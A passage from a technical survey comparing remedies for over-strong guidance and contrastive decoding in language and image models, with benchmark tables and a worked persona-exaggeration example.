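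| Instruct: S-IFEval | 66.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Tuned: Handwritten | 66.5 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| Tuned: Distractors | 81.3 | 82.7 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| Tuned: S-Rules | 85.3 / 85.3 | 84.3 / 86.6 | 84.3 / 86.4 | 84.8 / 86.0 | 84.4 / 85.8 | 84.4 / 86.1 |
| Tuned: TensorTrust | 77.8 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| Tuned: S-IFEval | 84.0 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 83.4 |

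The Instruct model improved on all five benchmarks at its best weights. The gains were large on Distractors (up to 15.5 points) and S-IFEval (up to 10.6, at γ = 1.9), and on both the confidence intervals with and without guidance mostly don't overlap. The smaller gains on Handwritten and TensorTrust could partly be chance, and the S-Rules score hardly changed. The tuned model's gains were at most 2.6 points, all within the margin of error. Training had already taught it much of what guidance was meant to add, and on every benchmark it scored higher without guidance than the Instruct model did at any weight.

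Neither model deteriorated much by γ = 2, but the threshold may not be the reason. Mu and colleagues also varied α and found that the threshold gave only "modest gains". They ran that comparison on the tuned model and S-Rules, where guidance had little effect, so it is weak evidence of how much a threshold helps when guidance does real damage. The benchmarks also check only whether a response obeys its instructions, so a repetitive or absurdly exaggerated response could pass.

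### Separating the threshold from the contrast

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show more directly that quality can fall with a threshold in place. They used the guided rule with LLaMA models as experts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the contrast. With α = 0.1, and always taking the top-scoring token, they measured accuracy on grade-school maths problems:

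| Expert | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 10.7% | 11.5% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| LLaMA 13B | 17.0% | 21.0% | 22.9% | 20.4% |
| LLaMA 30B | 35.2% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| LLaMA 65B | 51.0% | 57.7% | 56.8% | 44.6% |

The largest model gained almost seven points at γ = 1.25 but was more than six points below its starting level at γ = 2. A wrong digit is often a plausible token, so a threshold can't be expected to exclude it. In a sample of 100 problems at γ = 1.5, arithmetic errors rose from four to eight, while missing steps and misunderstandings became slightly less common. These results fit that explanation, though the sample is small. O'Brien and Lewis found that the exact value of α made little difference at weights below 2.

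They then kept the threshold and removed the contrast. When the model sampled a single answer, the threshold alone helped, because it made sampling more like always choosing the most likely token. When they took a majority vote over many answers, the threshold alone gave no benefit. The full method raised the 65B model's accuracy from 68% to 74% with 20 answers, so the contrast itself was useful in this case.

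Two studies of models that describe images came to the opposite conclusion. Both studies contrast a model's predictions for an image with its predictions for a degraded version, to discourage it from mentioning things that aren't there. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked whether a picture contains a phone and gives "No", the right answer, a 91.2% chance and "Yes" 8.8%. A threshold of 0.1 removes "Yes", so sampling always gives "No", even without contrast. Across three models and three sets of yes/no questions, the threshold alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. The three contrastive methods, which also use the threshold, raised it by 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0 points.

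*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* made a similar comparison for captions at γ = 2. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the picture, so lower is better. One contrast added noise to the image, and the other removed its most useful parts. Both used a threshold of 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
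|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Noise contrast and threshold | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Removal contrast and threshold | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Threshold alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Always the most likely token | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

In five of the six comparisons, adding the contrast to the threshold made the captions less accurate, so the threshold didn't stop guidance from choosing worse words among the plausible ones. The size of the effect may differ in stories guided by personas, because these contrasts use damaged images instead and predictable wording helps captions more than it helps stories.

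Some strong contrasts work when only a limited set of tokens is allowed. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) shortens the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B. A much smaller model reads the reasoning so far under two instructions, one to be brief and one to double-check everything. The method adds five times the difference between the smaller model's two sets of logits to the large model's logits, and allows only tokens in the large model's top-p set. It has no equivalent γ because it combines three sets of predictions. Across seven benchmarks, it made the reasoning 31% shorter, while accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.9%.

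In Yang and colleagues' tests, guidance at a weight of just 1.5 lowered the same large model's score on competition maths by almost seven points. Truncation may explain part of the difference, but the choice of contrast probably matters more. Luo and Chen's two instructions lead to nearly the same predictions until the model has reached an answer, so guidance leaves most of the working unchanged.

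### Strict and loose thresholds

Chang and colleagues argue that a threshold reduces obvious blindness but doesn't eliminate it. A loose threshold allows answers like "Invertebrates", and one strict enough to remove them also removes much of the text's variety. Suppose the large model gives "Bees" 40% and "Invertebrates" 5%. An α of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 4%, so "Invertebrates" remains and can still be chosen. An α of 0.2 would remove it, along with every legitimate alternative less than a fifth as likely as the top token, at every step of the text.

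No value of α works for exaggeration in the four-token example. Values up to 0.5 keep "delighted", which guidance then promotes. Higher values leave only "good", so the model expresses no enthusiasm. *Mixture of Decoding* (2025), another method for models that describe images, uses a strict threshold of 0.5 for all its tasks. Li and colleagues found 0.1 robust across several kinds of text, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the need to tune the threshold among the method's drawbacks.

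Even a threshold of 0.1 reduces variety somewhat. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding*, answers sampled with that threshold and no contrast shared more vocabulary with the model's most likely answer than with ordinary samples. Their similarity to the most likely answer grew as the threshold rose.

A threshold can also trap a model in a loop. If a repeat has a 95% chance at each step, ordinary sampling escapes after 19 further repeats on average. With α = 0.1, the repeat is the only token left, so the loop continues until the repeat's probability falls to 91% or lower. Li and colleagues' method mostly avoided this problem, with a diversity score of 0.89 on Wikipedia passages, compared with 0.02 when GPT-2 XL always chose the most likely token. Their small amateur model was even more prone to repetition than the expert, so subtracting it steered the text away from loops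 while other candidates remained. Subtracting one persona prompt from another on the same model may not prevent loops in this way.

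## Does rescaling or varying the weight help?

A plausibility threshold limits which tokens guidance can choose but doesn't change the weight. Other remedies shrink the output of guidance or change the weight during generation. Image researchers developed most of the shrinking methods and have tested them on images, not on text. Researchers have tried guiding only some steps of text generation and adapting the weight to the situation. Nobody seems to have tested a weight that decreases as the text gets longer in an ordinary language model.

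### Fixing the colours

Imagen, an image generator from Google, predicts a finished image at every step, with pixel values that should lie between −1 and 1. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) found in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that large weights push these predictions out of range. The next step starts from an image unlike any in the training data, so the error can build up. Clipping every value to the valid range, which they call static thresholding, prevents blank images but leaves the colours oversaturated.

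Their dynamic thresholding sets a limit, s, at a chosen percentile of the absolute pixel values. If s is above 1, the method clips the prediction to the range from −s to s and divides it by s. Suppose three pixels have predicted values of 0.5, 1.2 and 2, and s is 2. Static thresholding gives 0.5, 1 and 1, which erases the difference between the last two. Dynamic thresholding gives 0.25, 0.6 and 1. Saharia and colleagues report that the images are more realistic and match their prompts better, especially at very large weights.

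Dynamic thresholding needs a known range of values, which latents don't have. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, use the spread of the values instead:

rescaled = guided × (standard deviation of the target prediction / standard deviation of the guided prediction)

final = φ × rescaled + (1 − φ) × guided

At φ = 1, the final prediction has the same spread as the unguided one, but the images look too plain. The paper recommends φ = 0.7 with a weight of 7.5. If guidance doubles the spread, this multiplies the guided prediction by 0.65. The model's FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better), improved from 22.96 to 21.66. However, this result includes three other fixes, so it doesn't show how much the rescaling contributed.

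### Adaptive projected guidance

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, change what guidance adds to the target prediction before adding it. They start from the guided rule in a rearranged form:

guided = target prediction + (γ − 1) × Δ

Here Δ is the target prediction minus the contrast prediction. They split Δ into a part parallel to the target prediction and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the parallel part multiplies every pixel by the same factor, which mostly raises contrast and saturation. The perpendicular part changes the pixels relative to one another, and they found it accounts for most of the improvement in quality.

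For a two-pixel image with a target prediction of (0.8, 0.6) and a Δ of (0.4, 0.1), ordinary guidance at γ = 4 gives (2.0, 0.9). The part of Δ parallel to the prediction is about (0.30, 0.23), and removing it before applying guidance gives (1.09, 0.22). The length of the prediction, originally 1, grows to 1.11 instead of 2.19.

The method has two more steps. The first limits the length of Δ to a maximum, r, by multiplying Δ by r / ‖Δ‖ whenever it is longer. The second, reverse momentum, subtracts a fraction of the previous steps' differences, so that guidance doesn't keep pushing in the same direction. Sadat and colleagues removed each component in turn from an ImageNet model, EDM2-S, at γ = 4:

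| Version | FID | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 10.42 | 0.46 |
| Full method | 6.49 | 0.33 |
| Without projection | 6.63 | 0.37 |
| Without the limit on length | 7.93 | 0.34 |
| Without reverse momentum | 6.85 | 0.33 |

They credit projection with most of the reduction in saturation, but the other two components also contributed, lowering saturation from 0.46 to 0.37 without it. The limit on length mattered most for FID. With Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 15, the full method reduced saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 but improved FID only from 26.29 to 25.35.

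### Damping the broad areas of colour

In *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, Song and Lai (2025) trace oversaturation to an image's low-frequency content, which is its broad areas of colour rather than its fine detail. Removing the fine detail during generation left the images oversaturated, but removing the broad areas that changed least from one step to the next reduced the oversaturation. They argue that small, steady adjustments in these areas add up, while larger ones tend to fluctuate and cancel.

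Their method measures how much the low-frequency part of each prediction has changed at every location since the previous step. Where the change is less than the mean plus one standard deviation, it halves the low-frequency values used in the guidance difference. They chose a half because they expected about two thirds of locations to fall below this threshold. Under the normal distribution they assume, about 84% would, so the factor is best seen as a setting that worked in practice.

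They compared FID with ordinary guidance and with adaptive projected guidance:

| Model | γ | Ordinary guidance | Adaptive projected guidance | Low-frequency method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 5 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 10 | 96.4 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 112.7 | 105.8 | 94.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 5 | 32.8 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 10 | 33.6 | 32.7 | 30.0 |
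| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 15 | 45.4 | 34.6 | 33.9 |

The remedies help most at γ = 15, where ordinary guidance does the most damage. Even so, both models did worse with the low-frequency method at γ = 15 than with ordinary guidance at γ = 5. Adaptive projected guidance also helped less in this study than in its original tests, reducing saturation only from 0.39 to 0.36 with Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 15. The two studies used different settings, which may strongly affect how much it helps.

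### What rescaling would do to text

Dividing a language model's guided scores by a constant is the same as raising the temperature, so it can't change which token comes first. Limiting the length of Δ works differently, because it shrinks only what guidance adds to the target prompt's prediction. Halving that addition at γ = 3 gives the same result as γ = 2. The table applies these changes to the four-token example, treating "other" as one token:

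| Change at γ = 3 | "good" | "delighted" | "WOWZA" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 2.6% | 97% |
| Guided scores halved | 6% | 13% | 80% |
| Standard deviation rescaling, φ = 0.7 | 4% | 9% | 87% |
| Standard deviation rescaling, φ = 1 | 7% | 15% | 77% |
| Addition from guidance halved | 24% | 36% | 40% |

Halving the guided scores lowers the probability of "WOWZA" from 97% to 80%, but it remains by far the most likely token. Rescaling therefore reduces overconfidence but doesn't undo the reordering caused by guidance. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance reorders the leading tokens in a real model too, so this limitation isn't specific to the example. A higher temperature also raises the probability of unlikely tokens, which could make incoherent text worse.

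Standard deviation rescaling has a further problem in text. At any position, almost all the tokens in a real vocabulary don't fit, and these would largely determine the standard deviation, so the method would set the temperature mostly according to tokens that the model has almost no chance of choosing.

Projection is even more sensitive to those tokens. In the four-token example, removing the part of the log ratio parallel to the target's log probabilities (after subtracting the mean from each) reduces the probability of "WOWZA" to 2% at γ = 3. But if "other" is 1,000 equally likely words instead of one token, the same calculation gives "WOWZA" more than 99%, even though the inputs for the first three words are the same. Most of a vocabulary is irrelevant at any given step, unlike the pixels in an image, so a text version would need some way to decide which tokens to include.

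Limiting the length of Δ and reversing momentum seem more promising. Limiting the length would automatically lower the weight at steps where the two prompts disagree most. Reverse momentum would penalise words that guidance had just promoted. If "WOWZA" had a ratio of 100 at two steps in a row, a momentum of −0.5 would cut its effective ratio to 10 at the second. This might make a persona's most characteristic marker repeat less often, though it could also suppress a word that belongs in the sentence twice.

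The low-frequency method has no direct counterpart in text, because tokens don't have neighbours the way pixels do. Dynamic thresholding doesn't transfer well either, since log probabilities have no upper limit that guidance could harmfully exceed. Dividing the scores by s would again only change the temperature, and clipping the highest scores would make the top tokens equally likely.

A cap on each token's log ratio would target exaggeration more directly. Capping the ratio at 10 in the term that guidance adds would give "WOWZA" a 23% chance at γ = 3 and "delighted" a 63% chance. This cap appears to be untested.

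### Guiding only some steps

The weight can also vary during generation. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found that guidance harms images early in generation, when they are mostly noise, and is largely unnecessary near the end. Applying guidance only in the middle improved the best FID on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels from 1.81 to 1.40 and saved computation.

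In LLaDA, by contrast, guidance helped mostly in the early steps. Both results suggest that late guidance helps little, but they differ on the effect of early guidance.

A model that writes from left to right has no equivalent of noise level, so Yang and colleagues choose steps by uncertainty. Their method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and applies a weight of 1.5 only when the entropy is above a threshold. Adding the "OUTPUT ERROR" contrast just before the uncertain token avoids storing a second copy of the context. The table shows changes in average score, in percentage points, on their six benchmarks other than AIME, with a threshold of 0.5:

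| Model | Guidance at every token | Guidance at uncertain tokens | Share of tokens guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | +3.5 | +9.3 | 22% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | +0.8 | +1.7 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | +3.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.2 | +3.0 | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.7 | +0.9 | 31% |

Selective guidance did better with all five models, and it turned a loss into a small gain for the strongest one. Part of DeepSeek's improvement comes from the science questions on which it had repeated itself. It scored 29% on those questions without guidance, 32% with guidance at every token and 52% with selective guidance.

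On the AIME problems, guiding Qwen3-8B only at steps where entropy was above 1.5 raised its score from 73.8% to 78.3%, or 11 more correct answers out of 240. Guiding it only at its more confident steps lowered the score.

Selective guidance would probably do less for caricature. A persona's markers tend to appear where many continuations are possible, such as the start of a reply, and the method would still guide those steps. The four-token example has an entropy of 1.34 bits (0.93 nats) under the target prompt. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would therefore apply the full weight there, and at γ = 3 "WOWZA" would still reach 97%.

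### Letting disagreement set the weight

Context-aware decoding uses guidance to make a model rely on a supplied document. The target prompt contains the document and a question, and the contrast prompt contains only the question. A fixed weight helps when the document contradicts what the model learned in training, but it can make the model's answers worse when the two agree.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, set the weight separately for each token:

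γ = 1 + JSD

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common, so the weight always stays between 1 and 2. They tested the method on six sets of questions, always taking the top token. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, later tested it on five sets, four of which draw on the same datasets. These are the average percentages of exactly matching answers for the three models that both studies used:

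| Model | Study | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 1 + JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Wang and colleagues | 56.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Jiang and colleagues | 42.2 | 28.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wang and colleagues | 60.4 | 49.1 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Jiang and colleagues | 35.4 | 13.2 | 32.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Wang and colleagues | 57.7 | 35.8 | 60.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Jiang and colleagues | 36.6 | 16.4 | 34.6 |

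Both studies show that the adaptive weight avoids most of the damage from a fixed weight of 2, but their results differ on whether it beats ordinary prompting. Much of the gain Wang and colleagues found comes from NQ-SWAP, a question set in which every document contains a deliberately altered answer. Without that set, the adaptive weight slightly lowers Llama 3 8B's average, from 62.9% to 62.6%, and raises the averages of Llama 2 and Mistral by only about 0.7 points each.

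Tuning a fixed weight did not work as well as adapting the weight. Wang and colleagues chose the best fixed weight for Llama 3 8B on each of the other five sets, which gave values of 1.25 or 1.5. The average score was 59.2%, below ordinary prompting. They also measured how much guidance reordered the top 20 tokens. A fixed weight of 2 reordered them about as much whether the document agreed with the model's memory or contradicted it, whereas the adaptive weight reordered them less when the two agreed.

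Jiang and colleagues examined the errors that appeared as the fixed weight rose to 2 on questions where both the document and the model's memory were right. Llama 3 8B kept writing after answering, so its score fell from 82% at γ = 0.75 to 21% at γ = 2. Qwen2.5-7B tended to stop too soon, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral 7B produced strings of underscores and scraps of web pages. Guidance acts on the end-of-text token as it does on any other, so a small difference between the prompts can make answers much too long or too short. Exact matching exaggerates some of these failures because it counts a correct answer followed by extra words as wrong.

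Their own method can also move the weight below 1. The weight is 1 + JSD when the model is more confident in its top token with the document than without it, and 1 − JSD otherwise. On questions where the document was wrong but the model knew the answer, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 4.5% with ordinary prompting to 33.3%. But Qwen2.5-7B's score dropped from 60.4% to 48.4% on one standard set. Confidence is also a doubtful signal for personas. The model may be more confident about the next word under a neutral prompt than under an enthusiastic one, but that is no reason to prefer the neutral word.

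Wang and colleagues' rule would almost eliminate caricature in the four-token example, but mainly because it would hardly use guidance. The JSD between the two prompts is only 0.085, which gives a weight of 1.085 and raises "WOWZA" from 1% to 1.4% and "Delighted" from 30% to 32%. JSD depends mostly on tokens with sizeable probabilities, so a rare word with a very high ratio barely affects it. This is a useful safeguard, but someone who wanted noticeably more enthusiasm would need to multiply the JSD by a constant and would face the usual problem of choosing its size.

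### Longer text and decaying weights

The best evidence for adaptive weights in longer text comes from summaries. Wang and colleagues found that the two predictions start out similar, perhaps because summaries tend to open with generic phrases, so they set a minimum weight of 1.3. They scored how well Llama 3 70B's summaries agreed with the source documents, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Documents | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | Adaptive, at least 1.3 |
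|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (CNN-DM) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 95.0 |
| News articles (XSum) | 85.3 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| Meetings and interviews (TofuEval) | 76.7 | 83.9 | 85.1 |

The adaptive weight did best on all three, although by only half a point on XSum. The scores measure factual agreement, so they don't show whether the method reduces repetition.

A decaying weight would start high and fall towards 1, which is the opposite of what the low early disagreement in these summaries suggests doing. Suppose the part of the weight above 1 shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 50 tokens, starting from γ = 3. The weight would be 1.74 after 50 tokens and 1.10 after 150. If the four-token choice came up at each of these points, the chance of picking "WOWZA" would be 97% at the start, 19% after 50 tokens and 1.5% after 150.

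A falling scale could limit the errors and loops that build up in long text. But the opening would still be exaggerated, and the model would use it as context for everything that follows. A short period of low guidance at the start might reduce that exaggeration. A falling scale did help the language model that denoises numerical vectors, but that model revises its whole text as it goes.

The weight can also vary between prompts but stay fixed within each output. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Prompt-Aware Classifier Free Guidance for Diffusion Models*, trained a small network to predict the best weight from the prompt. With Stable Diffusion XL, a white car looked best at a weight of 3 and a detailed bowl of fruit at 8. The average gain was small (FID improved from 31.04 to 30.74), and they tested only images and audio. The best weights for text also vary widely between tasks, so a similar predictor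 could be worth trying on language models.

### Replacing the straight line

All of these methods still extrapolate logits in a straight line, or rescale the result. Chang and colleagues change the extrapolation itself. Their asymptotic probability decoding, which they designed to avoid obvious blindness, looks at a token's probability in several models of increasing size and fits a curve that levels off:

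probability at size s = limit + a × exp(−b (s − d))

Here s is the logarithm of model size, and a, b and d set the shape of the curve. The curve's limit is the forecast for an infinitely large model. If a token's probability rises with model size, the method fits the curve to one minus that probability. "Bees" can then remain more probable than "Invertebrates" if all the models give "Bees" the higher probability.

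Fitting curves for every token during generation would be slow. Chang and colleagues instead fine-tune the small model so that subtracting its logits from the large model's gives roughly the forecast probabilities. Generation then costs no more than contrastive decoding. They used a million lines of Wikipedia for the fine-tuning and tested the method on encyclopedia-style continuations, sampling from at most 20 tokens with a top-p of 0.6:

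| Large model | Method | Names not found in relevant articles | Sentences supported by the articles | Continuations with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Contrastive decoding | 40.9% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Asymptotic probability decoding | 40.0% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| OPT-6.7B | Contrastive decoding | 36.0% | 11.7% | 2.5% |
| OPT-6.7B | Asymptotic probability decoding | 32.3% | 13.4% | 5.2% |

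The text became more factual, but severe repetition, another fault of extrapolation, roughly doubled. This may be a side effect of restoring obvious words, since a repeated word is often the obvious next one.

On questions with known answers, the researchers measured the perplexity of the correct answer, where lower is better:

| Test | Pythia 6.9B | Contrastive decoding | Asymptotic probability decoding | Pythia 12B |
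|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
| Science, with relevant facts (QASC) | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| Science, question only (QASC) | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |

The two science rows are the best evidence for the paper's explanation. The new method clearly beats contrastive decoding only when the relevant facts are added, which makes the answer more obvious. The test included only questions whose correct answer was among the large model's top 20 tokens, so the results don't cover correct answers ranked below the top 20.

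The method requires fine-tuning, a family of models trained on the same data that includes some very small ones, and a setting that varies between families. The fine-tuning matters for quality as well as speed. Fitting the curves during generation instead gave a LAMBADA perplexity of 2.28, slightly worse than Pythia 6.9B alone.

Extrapolating every token may also be a mistake. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends the trend in token probabilities across a model's last few layers, but only when the last layer changes the prediction sharply, and only for leading tokens whose probability has risen or fallen steadily. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, LLaMA 7B scored 36.1% with this method, 32.7% without the extrapolation and 30.5% with all tokens extrapolated.

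Neither method contrasts two prompts, so their results don't show how they would affect a persona. The four-token example suggests that working with probabilities could make a large difference. Extending each probability linearly to γ = 3, setting negative values to zero and rescaling the rest gives "delighted" 53%, "good" 45% and "WOWZA" 2%. "WOWZA" gains little because its probability differs by only about one percentage point between the prompts, even though it is 100 times as likely under one prompt as under the other. To fit a curve that levels off, a persona version would need several prompts of increasing strength, such as "slightly enthusiastic" and "very enthusiastic", in place of models of different sizes.
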